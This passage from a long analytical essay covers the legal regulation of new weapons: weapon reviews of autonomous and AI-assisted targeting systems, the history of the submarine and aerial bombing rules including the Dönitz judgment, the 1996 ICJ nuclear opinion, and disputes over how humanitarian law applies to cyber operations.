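Suppose, for example, that engineers retrain a munition's software on images from a new front. Its purpose, range and warhead stay the same, but it may now mistake more tractors for armoured vehicles. A lawyer who looks only at its function would see nothing new. Australia therefore plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, though Buchan thinks the article does not require this. If software keeps learning after deployment, there may be no clear moment to repeat the review.

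Software that only recommends targets may escape review. A 1979 US Army regulation limited a weapon system to the weapon and the parts that directly cause injury or damage, which would exclude a program that compiles a list of names. The Netherlands and Switzerland take a broader view and review a missile together with the targeting sensor it depends on. Buchan would review Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which propose people and structures as targets, as means of warfare, even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain would not count as a means of warfare. Goussac and Liivoja prefer to avoid the argument over categories by reviewing any military AI whose functions international law regulates.

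### A worked example of error rates

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a loitering munition recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. It attacks any vehicle it classes as military, and the army launches enough munitions to attack every vehicle classed that way.

In an area with 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles, the munitions hit on average 47.5 military vehicles (95% of 50) and 1 civilian vehicle (2% of 50), so about 2% of the attacks hit civilian vehicles. In an area with 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles, the same munitions, with the same error rates, hit on average 4.75 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 68% of the attacks hit civilian vehicles.

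| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Expected correct attacks | Expected wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 500 | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |
| 5 | 10 | 4.75 | 0.2 | 4% |

The result changes because the second area has 100 civilian vehicles for every military one, so even a small error rate produces many mistaken attacks. At about 48 civilian vehicles for each military one, half of the attacks are on civilian vehicles. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully advertise 95% recognition for a munition that mostly destroys civilian cars.

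A reviewer who approved the munition without conditions would be approving its use in both areas. The reviewer could instead allow it only where there are no more than two civilian vehicles for each military one, as in the table's last row, or only against tanks, which look less like civilian traffic. In an area with 500 civilian vehicles, the restriction to tanks would have to cut the rate of mistaken identity from 2% to about 0.02% to bring the share of attacks that are wrong back to 2%. This assumes that all five military vehicles were tanks and that the munition still recognised 95% of them.

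The reviewer would have to demonstrate any such improvement with tests in similar surroundings, since the error rates may change with weather, terrain and local vehicles. IHL also sets no acceptable percentage of mistaken attacks, so two reviewers could look at the same table and choose different limits.

Armies have long applied restrictions of this kind to their most automated weapons. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) describes missile-defence systems such as Phalanx and Patriot as generally limited to defence against other machines, in settings such as the sea or air where few civilians are at risk. People activate and monitor these systems and can override them. The same calculation applies to a human gunner, but a gunner who has just hit a family car may stop firing, whereas the munition in the example goes on attacking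 whatever it classes as military.

Once the weapon is in service, the commander has to keep to the conditions, normally with a legal adviser's help. At a 2023 expert meeting in Sydney, participants stressed that users and their advisers need to know the conditions for which a reviewer approved a weapon. Engineers can build some limits into the weapon, for instance by preventing the munition from arming outside a set area. A limit on civilian traffic is harder to build in, because someone has to know how many vehicles are on the road at that hour. Article 36 does not require the reviewer to follow up, and no outside body checks whether troops observe the conditions. A foreign buyer would have to set its own conditions.

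### The main safeguard, or each state its own judge

The argument for relying on reviews is that the duty already exists, covers weapons that nobody has yet imagined, and applies before they harm anyone. Reviewers can also see classified test data that a government would be unlikely to show a foreign inspector. Sanders and Copeland (2020) write in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that reviews, if states do them properly, are "a critical mechanism" for keeping out inherently unlawful autonomous weapons and restricting others to circumstances in which they perform reliably. States would still need reviews under a new treaty, to check that their weapons complied with it.

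The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, welcomes better reviews but considers them insufficient for autonomous weapons. It argues that only a multilateral agreement can give all states clear boundaries. The record partly supports this objection. The government that wants a weapon also judges whether it is lawful, usually in secret, and outsiders cannot tell how often a review has stopped or restricted one. Goussac and Liivoja, who think reviews can be a "potent safeguard", accept that national reviews do not have the same effect as international regulation and that states have no agreed way to verify one another's military AI.

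More openness about reviews would help, and France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a March 2025 meeting in Geneva where government experts described their national practice. The draft text under negotiation in Geneva includes a paragraph on reviews, though Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, pointed out that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation.

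Publishing review procedures would show which states conduct reviews, and might embarrass some of the others into starting. But it would not settle what reviewers should decide. Two ministries could test the same munition, obtain the same error rates and still disagree about how much human control the law requires, because there is no agreed rule on this.

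## Submarines and bombing from the air

Submarines and bombers entered service decades before Article 36 existed, so no government had to review them. But governments argued about which old rules covered them, and wrote some of the answers into treaties. Navies and air forces then used both weapons in world wars that each side feared losing outright, which tested those rules severely.

### The cruiser rules

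Navies have long attacked an enemy's trade as well as its fleet. By the nineteenth century, custom had settled the rules for doing this, which lawyers call the cruiser rules or prize rules. A warship had to signal a merchant ship to stop, and could fire into it only if it refused or fled. A boarding party then checked its papers and cargo. If the ship belonged to the enemy, or was a neutral carrying contraband (goods that would help the enemy fight), the warship could seize it and send it to port, where a prize court ruled on the seizure. A captain who could not bring the ship in could sometimes sink it, but only after moving everyone aboard to safety. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare*, contemporaries would have condemned sinking a ship with its crew and passengers still aboard as "unjustifiable homicide".

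These rules suited a cruiser with armour, heavy guns and a crew of hundreds. A submarine of 1914 had a few dozen men, no room for prisoners and a thin hull. One shell from a merchant ship could leave it unable to dive. It was slow under water and depended on staying unseen. To stop and search a ship, it had to surface and wait nearby while the ship's radio operator reported its position.

Submarines could still follow the rules in the right conditions. The German captain Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière sank nearly 200 ships in the First World War, more than any other submariner, most of them in the Mediterranean. He usually surfaced, ordered the crew into their boats and sank the empty ship with gunfire, which also saved torpedoes. This worked against lone, unarmed ships. Once the enemy armed its merchant ships or sailed them in convoys, a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was likely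 to come under fire, and following the rules meant giving up most of what made the weapon useful.

### The First World War

Some states had wanted to ban submarines at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, but others valued them too highly, and in 1914 no treaty dealt with them. The United States insisted that the cruiser rules bound submarines like any other warship. Germany relied on the enemy's conduct rather than arguing that a new kind of vessel was exempt. Britain had declared the whole North Sea a military area and was stopping food bound for Germany, so in February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone and announced it would sink enemy merchant ships there without warning.

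On 7 May 1915 a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, more than 100 of them American. *Fathoming Under the Sea* recounts that Germany accepted liability and offered reparations after American protests. By May 1916 Germany had promised not to sink merchant ships, inside or outside the war zone, without saving the people aboard. For some months its submarines largely kept to the cruiser rules. The British, meanwhile, had armed merchant ships, told captains to ram submarines and sent out warships disguised as tramp steamers to lure submarines to the surface, so each government could justify its own breaches as a response to the other's.

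In December 1916 the chief of the German naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American troops could affect the war. Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February 1917. Its submarines sank about 860,000 tons in April, but the United States entered the war that month, largely because of the submarine campaign, and convoys then cut the losses. Over the whole war German submarines sank more than 5,000 ships totalling over twelve million tons, according to *The Silent Service* (Hart and Wallace, Lieber Institute, 2025). Germany had kept the rule while it feared American entry more than it hoped for victory at sea, and dropped it when that balance changed.

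### Putting the old rule into a new text

Britain lived on imports and owned the largest surface fleet, so it had the most to lose from submarines. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 it proposed abolishing them, but France, Italy and Japan refused. Elihu Root, an American delegate, proposed rules for their use instead. The resulting treaty restated the cruiser rules and required a submarine that could not follow them to let the merchant ship go. Anyone who broke these rules, even on a superior's orders, would be liable to trial as if for piracy. The five signatories also agreed not to use submarines against one another's trade at all. Watts reports that the American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints and 4,000 against. But the treaty needed ratification by all five signatories, and France never ratified it, according to the U.S. Naval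 Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*.

Britain tried again to abolish submarines at the London Naval Conference of 1930, this time with American support, and failed again. The conference settled on Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which was more modest than Root's text and contained no piracy clause or general ban on attacking trade. Submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships toward merchant ships. Unless a merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted, no warship could sink it without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather allowed and either land was close or another ship could take the people aboard.

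The drafters presented Article 22 as a statement of existing law and gave it no time limit, so it outlived the rest of the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The London Protocol of 6 November 1936 repeated it word for word and invited every other state to accept it. Japan signed, although it had abandoned the limits on naval building. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*, the official list of parties, records that Germany joined on 23 November. A British minister told Parliament that the Protocol had 11 signatories and 37 further members by July 1938 (Hansard 1938). *Submarine and Place of Safety*, a wartime law journal note, states that every maritime power then fighting had accepted the Protocol.

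The Protocol therefore extended existing law through a new instrument. Its text ruled out any argument that different rules applied to submarines, and nearly every important state had joined. It did not define a merchant ship, though states had noticed that gap in 1922. It also did not specify whether a ship was resisting if it carried a gun, sailed in a convoy or radioed a submarine's position.

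### How fast the Protocol gave way

Germany began the Second World War with prize regulations copied almost word for word from the Protocol. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser, and the German government denied responsibility.

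Germany soon made official exceptions. The Nuremberg judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, lists the orders. In September German submarines received permission to attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel. On 17 October Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships, because British ships were carrying guns and reporting submarines by radio. By 18 January 1940 captains could also sink neutral ships, except American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ones, in waters near the enemy coast where Germany could blame a mine. The Protocol had protected British ships for about six weeks and most neutral ships near Britain for about four months.

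The United States abandoned the rule in the Pacific on 7 December 1941, when its chief of naval operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. This was a sharper break than Germany's, because the United States had drafted the 1922 rules and backed abolishing submarines in 1930. A joint US Army and Navy committee later credited American submarines with sinking 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, about 4.8 million tons and more than half of Japan's merchant losses. German submarines sank roughly 2,800 merchant ships, about 14 million tons, though the counts vary with what each historian includes. Watts concludes that no major naval power kept to the Protocol.

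### The Dönitz judgment

The Nuremberg tribunal tried Dönitz in 1945–46, partly for unrestricted submarine warfare. The prosecution relied heavily on his order of September 1942 that forbade captains to rescue survivors. He had issued it after a German submarine, U-156, sank the British troopship *Laconia*, found that it carried some 1,800 Italian prisoners of war, and surfaced to save as many people as possible. The captain, Werner Hartenstein, broadcast the submarine's position and displayed a Red Cross flag, but an American bomber attacked while survivors were on deck and in lifeboats alongside. The episode shows that a captain's duty under the Protocol to put people in safety could expose the submarine to air attack, because it had to stay on the surface.

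Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from the first day, and that its submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors when doing so added undue risk. Kranzbühler also argued, in a speech available from Harvard Law School, that the naval powers had deliberately left the criminal penalties of 1922 out of the 1930 text.

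The judges would not convict Dönitz for attacks on British armed merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, ordered them to ram submarines and made them part of its naval warning system. They did find that sinking neutral ships in declared zones violated the Protocol. Both sides had used such zones in 1914–18, and the states that wrote the Protocol with that experience in mind made no exception for them. The judges also found the orders against rescue unlawful, even if aircraft had made rescue too dangerous, because a captain who could not rescue the people aboard a ship was not allowed to sink it. They did not find it proved that Dönitz had ordered the killing of survivors.

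The tribunal found these violations but declined to punish Dönitz for them. It cited Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. In PHDN's text, "the sentence of Dönitz is not assessed" on those breaches. Dönitz served ten years for other crimes, so the title of *How a US War Crime Against a German Rescue Mission Helped Exonerate* (2025), a press account, overstates the result. In 1946 the judges still treated the Protocol as binding law after all the main navies had ignored it, but they would not punish a German admiral for what the victors had also done.

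W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer whose work Watts summarises, thinks the Protocol was bound to fail. In his view, its sponsors had failed to make the submarine useless through disarmament and tried to do it through humanitarian rules instead, which navies that depended on submarines were never going to accept in a war. The British motives support this view. But Germany could have joined the Protocol for show and ignored it from the first day, and its early orders suggest that it saw some disadvantage in ignoring it, chiefly the reaction of neutral states.

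The Protocol is still in force. The Swedish legal database lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties, and the San Remo Manual of 1994 restates the rule. Later practice and manuals have accepted much of the tribunal's exception, so a merchant ship may lose its protection if it sails in an enemy convoy, carries offensive weapons or passes information to the enemy's intelligence system. In a long war, few enemy merchant ships might fall outside those categories. The rule has hardly been tested since 1945, as Hart and Wallace found only three submarine attacks up to early 2025, all on warships.

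### Balloons and "by whatever means"

By contrast, states tried to ban bombing from the air before anyone could do it well. In 1899 the Hague Peace Conference prohibited "the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons", or by similar new methods, for five years. Delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but an American delegate reopened the question, arguing that although balloons could not yet be aimed, steerable airships might soon strike more accurately and so more humanely. The ban applied only in wars where every belligerent had joined it, which excluded nearly all colonial wars. Britain did not join.

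By 1907 aircraft had improved and governments had changed their positions. Britain wanted to renew the ban, since aircraft threatened a country that relied on its navy for protection. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewal, and Arthur Kuhn, an American lawyer writing in 1910, attributed their opposition mainly to their lead in aeronautics. The 1907 conference extended the ban until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. The declaration is therefore still formally in force, according to an ICRC note that Encyclopedia.pub quotes, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it.

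The same conference also extended Article 25 of the Hague Regulations, which already forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. Delegates added the words "by whatever means" so that it would cover attacks from the air. The change bound every party to the regulations, so on paper undefended towns were protected from air attack.

The ban on bombarding undefended towns did little to limit bombing from the air, because its test came from land warfare. An army has no need to shell a town it can march into, but a bomber crew cannot occupy a town. A city far behind the front might hold an arms factory and no troops, and nobody could say whether it was "defended". If a few anti-aircraft guns made it so, the rule left the whole city open to attack. A companion treaty of 1907 on naval bombardment had a better rule, which allowed ships to fire on military works, depots and certain factories even in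 undefended ports.

An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane near Tripoli in 1911. James Garner wrote in *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare* that there were few treaty rules and almost no custom on air warfare when the First World War began. German raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain and 275 civilians in Paris, and Allied raids killed 746 German civilians. Governments still felt a need to justify their raids. In 1915 France defended a raid on German factories by saying that the factories made poison gas.

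### The 1923 air rules

The Washington conference appointed a commission of jurists to decide whether new weapons required changes to the law. Delegates from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met in The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923, with military officers as technical advisers. John Bassett Moore, an American international lawyer, chaired the commission. The most difficult question was how far behind the front aircraft could bomb. The Netherlands and Japan wanted to forbid any bombing of towns outside the area of ground fighting. Italy would have allowed attacks on military targets there if no civilian suffered. The American proposal, the loosest, would have permitted an attack if the target was important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

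The ICRC's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923) contains the commission's compromise. Article 22 forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. Article 24 dropped the test of whether a town was defended and allowed bombing only of military objectives, whose destruction would bring "an obvious military advantage". It listed the permitted targets, including troops, depots, transport lines used for military purposes, and important, well-known arms factories. Away from the ground fighting, a crew had to abstain if it could not hit the target without bombing the population indiscriminately. Near the front, it could bomb a town if the military concentration there was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. A state whose forces broke these rules owed compensation.

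According to Alexander (2007), the draft replaced the older legal categories with a distinction between military and civilian. In this account, lawyers before the war saw the people of an enemy country as citizens who shared its fate and deserved little protection.

But the draft left attackers a lot of freedom. Under its rules, the legality of an attack depended on where the crew aimed, and crews of the 1920s could not aim well. Elbridge Colby, an American officer, argued in 1925 that if 5 per cent of the bombs were likely to hit a legitimate target, the attacker was entitled to that 5 per cent wherever the others fell. Other writers wanted to treat munitions workers as targets while they were at work. The draft also reflected wars in Europe, and the discussion largely left out the people in Iraq whose villages Britain was bombing in the same years.

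No state adopted the rules. The Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law* says all the major powers criticised them as unrealistic. Hansard records that in April 1930 a British minister told Parliament that the powers could not agree on the draft and that Britain had taken no steps to ratify it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) still called the rules the best thinking so far on what a treaty might contain.

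### The disarmament conference and the bombing of cities

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, came closer to abolishing bombing from the air than any meeting before or since. President Hoover proposed scrapping all bombers. Opponents answered that a country could convert its airliners into bombers within days, so a ban would favour whoever had the largest civil fleet. A British draft of 1933 would have abolished bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", meaning the colonies. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the talks had petered out by 1934.

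The League of Nations then returned to the 1923 principles. In September 1938, after the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities, its Assembly resolved unanimously that intentional bombing of civilians was illegal and that crews could attack only identifiable military objectives and must not negligently hit civilians nearby. When war began a year later, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that the others did the same.

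Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month. Britain and Germany left each other's cities largely alone until the summer of 1940, but this restraint is poor evidence for the rule, because both also feared retaliation. After Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain authorised raids on industry in the Ruhr. At first the Royal Air Force tried to hit factories and railways. In August 1941 an official study of its photographs found that, of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. The air force concluded that it could hit cities and little else, and a directive of February 1942 made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of the campaign.

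The death tolls from bombing are uncertain because registers burned with the cities, refugees and forced labourers were often not listed, and governments had reasons to exaggerate or understate the numbers. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain. The historian Richard Overy estimates that about 350,000 people died in Germany, while an older West German estimate was close to 600,000. American surveyors estimated that about 330,000 civilians died in Japan, including those killed by the atomic bombs, and other estimates exceed 500,000. The raid on Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March 1945 probably killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people. In Dresden, where propagandists claimed 200,000 dead, a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that up to 25,000 had died.

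Nobody stood trial at Nuremberg for bombing cities as such. Telford Taylor, an American prosecutor there, later explained that the Allies had bombed cities too extensively for the tribunals to take up the question. The tribunal did find that Dönitz had broken a treaty on submarine warfare. For bombing, prosecutors would have had to start from a draft that no government had ratified and a clause on undefended towns that had never suited air attack. Even if the law had been clear, Allied conduct would probably have kept the charge out of court.

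### Codification in 1977

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protected civilians in enemy hands but contained almost no rules on bombing them. By the US Air Force's own assessment, American bombers in the Korean War left 18 of North Korea's 22 main cities at least half destroyed. In 1956 the ICRC drafted rules to protect civilians from attack, but governments shelved the draft, partly because it would have restricted nuclear weapons.

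Additional Protocol I turned much of what the jurists had proposed 54 years earlier into binding law. It forbids attacks meant mainly to spread terror among civilians, as Article 22 of the draft did. It defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a "definite military advantage"; the draft required an "obvious" one. It applies one rule of proportionality everywhere, whereas the draft had different rules for the front and the rear. It also bans the wartime practice of treating several separate military targets in a city as a single target and bombing the whole area. These rules cover attacks on land targets from ships and aircraft as well as from the ground. States could not agree on how far the rules should govern fighting between ships, which is partly why the 1936 text still matters at sea.

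### Failure or template

On one reading, both cases show that rules fail when the weapon matters. Morton Royse, who studied aerial bombardment in the 1920s, expected the law to restrict a weapon less the more effective it was, and the next war confirmed this. States agreed to ban bombing from balloons while they expected little from it, and the ban lost support as aircraft improved. They accepted a strict written rule for submarines and dropped it within weeks or hours of needing them. Watts also thinks effectiveness helps make a weapon resistant to regulation.

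On the other reading, a rule should be judged over decades. Even a failed text keeps its subject within the law and gives later negotiators concepts and wording to build on, as the ban on explosive bullets did for the later ban on expanding ones. The League took its 1938 principles from the 1923 draft, and a Tokyo court relied on the draft in 1963 when it judged the atomic bombings unlawful. The ICRC notes that lawyers now consider large parts of the draft customary law. The continuity of wording between the 1923 and 1977 texts also supports this reading.

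The template argument convincingly explains where the 1977 rules came from, but it is a weaker defence of the earlier ones. The 1923 text existed throughout the Second World War and is not known to have saved a single city from destruction. It is also unclear how much of the later restraint comes from the rules. By 1977 the United States had used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam to destroy bridges that hundreds of earlier sorties had failed to bring down. An air force that can hit a bridge has less reason to burn the city around it, so following the rule now often serves military interests, which was not the case in 1942.

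## Nuclear weapons, cyber operations and armed drones

The disputes over submarines and bombers eventually ended in treaty rules on how forces may use them. For nuclear weapons, cyber operations and armed drones, governments have mostly done no more than declare that existing law applies. No treaty that binds the main users of these weapons sets general rules for using them in war.

### The World Court's 1996 opinion

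In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The question came out of the World Court Project, a campaign by groups of lawyers, doctors and peace activists, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026). Governments and courts treat an advisory opinion as strong evidence of the law, although it does not bind states.

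In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice looked first for a specific ban on nuclear weapons and found none. Some states had argued that radiation made a nuclear weapon a poisoned weapon, which the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already forbade. The judges replied that states had always understood those texts to cover only weapons whose main or sole effect is to poison or asphyxiate. They found that treaties on testing and possession might foreshadow a ban on use but did not amount to one. They also noted that when the nuclear powers promised not to use the weapons against Latin American states, they added exceptions, and no other party objected.

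The judges did not find a ban in customary law either. States disagreed about why nobody had used the weapons since 1945, and many had voted against the General Assembly resolutions that called their use illegal. The judges also noted that the first of those resolutions, in 1961, had derived the illegality from general principles, when the Assembly could simply have cited a specific customary rule if one had existed.

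The judges then turned to the general principles of humanitarian law and held that they apply to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". Russia, Britain and the United States had each told the Court that humanitarian law governed nuclear weapons, but states disagreed about whether such weapons could ever be used lawfully. Britain argued that a small warhead fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in thinly populated country might kill few civilians. Opponents answered that nobody can confine blast, heat and radiation to a military target.

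The judges accepted neither argument in full. They pointed out that no government defending limited use had specified the circumstances that would justify it or dealt with the risk that it would escalate. They found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, but could not say with certainty that every use would violate it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), they concluded that use would "generally be contrary" to that law, but could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

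The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven dissenters wanted to declare every use unlawful, so ten of the fourteen judges thought that use was at least generally illegal.

The passage on survival is the weakest part of the reasoning. It can be read as excusing a breach of IHL when a state's survival is threatened, yet the judges also held that a state acting in self-defence must obey IHL. Under that reading, the law would stop binding governments just when they most wanted to break it. The wording also allows a more charitable reading, that the judges lacked the facts to say whether any nuclear attack in such a case could comply with IHL.

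### What changed in nuclear doctrine

Under the US Army's 1956 manual, atomic weapons were not unlawful as such, because no custom or treaty restricted them. By 1995 the United States was telling the Court that the law of armed conflict governed nuclear weapons just as it governed conventional ones. President Obama's 2013 guidance required nuclear war plans to respect distinction and proportionality and forbade intentional attacks on civilians. Planners could still target military sites in or near cities, so the guidance did not rule out enormous civilian losses.

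Other positions hardly changed. When Britain and France joined Additional Protocol I, in 1998 and 2001, they declared that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons. The opinion led no state to give up its arsenal or its policy of deterrence. From 2010, Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the existence of the state was in danger, which is close to the case the Court left open. In November 2024, Russia lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

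The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude the talks. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear-armed states for failing to do so. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and in 2016 the Court dismissed them without ruling on the merits because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons, but none of the nine states that have them has joined.

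### Cyber operations at the United Nations

A cyber operation uses computer code to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. In 1999 lawyers at the US Defense Department concluded that existing law, particularly the law of war, applied to such operations with some further interpretation. Russia questioned whether any existing law applied and suggested a new legal regime. Visek (2025) writes in *International Law and Cyberspace* that Russia still makes versions of this argument twenty-five years later. Visek was acting legal adviser at the US State Department, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

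The dispute went to a series of UN expert groups, separate from the group on autonomous weapons. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, trace what each agreed. In 2013 experts from 15 states, including the United States, Russia and China, accepted that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. In 2015 a larger group listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable", without naming the body of law they come from. The next group broke up in 2017 without a report, partly over how the law applied. The experts first named IHL in 2021, noting that it applies only in armed conflict and that states needed to study further how and when its principles apply to cyber operations.

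From 2021 to 2025 a working group open to every UN member discussed whether international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to cyber operations in armed conflict. Most states held that it does. Russia, China, Cuba, Iran and a few others objected that saying so would legitimise cyber operations in war and turn cyberspace into a battlefield. The majority answered that IHL limits the harm in a war and does not authorise anyone to start one. The majority's argument is stronger, since nobody thinks the Geneva Conventions legitimise artillery. But the working group decided by consensus, so its final report of July 2025 mentions IHL only as a topic on which states had expressed different views.

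The need for consensus also led to the removal of a sentence on when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the test in the chair's first draft was how the operation's scale and effects compared with those of other uses of force. Russia, Cuba and Iran had the sentence deleted, although the European Union, Britain and Australia supported it.

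A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group. The chair had proposed a standing group within it on international law. The United States opposed this because some governments had said they would use such a group to promote new binding obligations. The European Union did not want to separate law from the other topics. The final design has a group on specific security challenges and another on helping states build expertise, but none on law. The Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in July 2026 and gave international law part of one day, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of notes from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

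### The Tallinn Manuals and national positions

While governments argued, a group of experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia wrote rules for cyber operations. The centre still hosts the project, according to the Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* (2026). The first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, covered cyber operations in war and those serious enough to start one. The second, published in 2017, added peacetime law and grew to 154 rules. The experts assumed that existing law applied and asked what it required, a question the UN groups had mostly avoided.

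Governments have since published their own positions. Gronke and Steinbrecher count 23 states with one in December 2021, another 12 by the end of the working group, and then Belgium and Slovenia. The total of 37 matches the October 2026 figure in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). The African Union, with 55 members, and the European Union, with 27, adopted common positions in 2024. Counted once each, a little over a hundred states now have a position, alone or through a regional body.

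ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, who found that 17 of NATO's 32 members had published their own positions by early 2026 and that the EU declaration covered 10 more. All the published positions accept that IHL applies fully to cyber operations in armed conflict, and none calls for a new treaty. Kasper and Veersalu warn that the positions vary in detail and that silence on a point does not mean agreement.

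### Is loss of function an "attack"?

Most of the rules that protect civilians in the conduct of hostilities apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Under all the NATO positions, a cyber operation is an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Malware that destroys a power station's turbine clearly qualifies, but malware that only stops equipment from working is harder to classify.

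On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. The damage spread across Europe, and a German company lost remote access to some 5,800 wind turbines, which kept running. The satellite network's operator said a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker.

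Most of the Tallinn experts would count a loss of function as damage if the repair required new physical parts. On that test, the legal answer seems to depend on whether the owner needed a new modem or only a reset. Israel said in 2020 that loss of function alone is not enough to make an operation an attack. France disagrees, and regards an operation as an attack if the equipment stops working, even temporarily, and somebody has to act to restore it. If France is right, the rule of proportionality required Russia to weigh the expected harm to civilian users before it disabled the network. On Israel's reading, the rule did not apply, however many civilians lost their connection.

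### Is data an "object"?

Attackers may not target civilian objects, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I described an object as something visible and tangible, and data is neither. In December 2024 hackers shut down Ukraine's state registers of births, marriages and property, and officials needed weeks to restore them. If the hackers had permanently erased the property register without damaging any computers, they would not have destroyed an object under the 1987 description, although a soldier who burned the same register on paper would have.

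Most of the Tallinn experts concluded that data is not an object, so erasing it counts as an attack only if something else stops working or somebody is hurt. Israel agrees that only tangible things are objects. Costa Rica treats civilian data as a civilian object, and France holds that the principle of distinction protects the content of civilian data. The narrow reading is closer to the older understanding of "object", but it gives little protection to tax records, pension files and bank balances in societies that no longer keep them on paper. Several NATO members say that the question needs more thought.

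### The Red Cross resolution and conduct in war

The 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes the parties to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross movement, went further than the UN. In October 2024 it adopted by consensus a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber activities in armed conflict. The resolution lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that protect civilians against these risks, but it does not settle what counts as an attack or an object. Brazil, Canada and others wanted to use the resolution's language in the UN report nine months later, but Russia denied that the work on protecting civilians was based on consensus, and the final text left that language out.

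There is little evidence of how states conduct cyber operations in war, because governments seldom admit to them and victims may conceal the damage. The best-documented cases come from Ukraine. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at the country's largest mobile operator and cut off some 24 million customers for days. Ukraine blamed Russian military intelligence. The scale of the disruption suggests that the hackers showed little concern for civilians. Missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's power grid than cyberattacks have, but this may be because missiles work better rather than because the attackers respected any legal limit on cyber operations.

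Other states have been slow to use the law they say applies. When the European Union blamed Russia in May 2022 for the satellite hack, it called the outages indiscriminate, a word from IHL, but it accused Russia of breaching voluntary expectations of responsible behaviour and did not allege a violation of IHL.

### Armed drones and the right to strike

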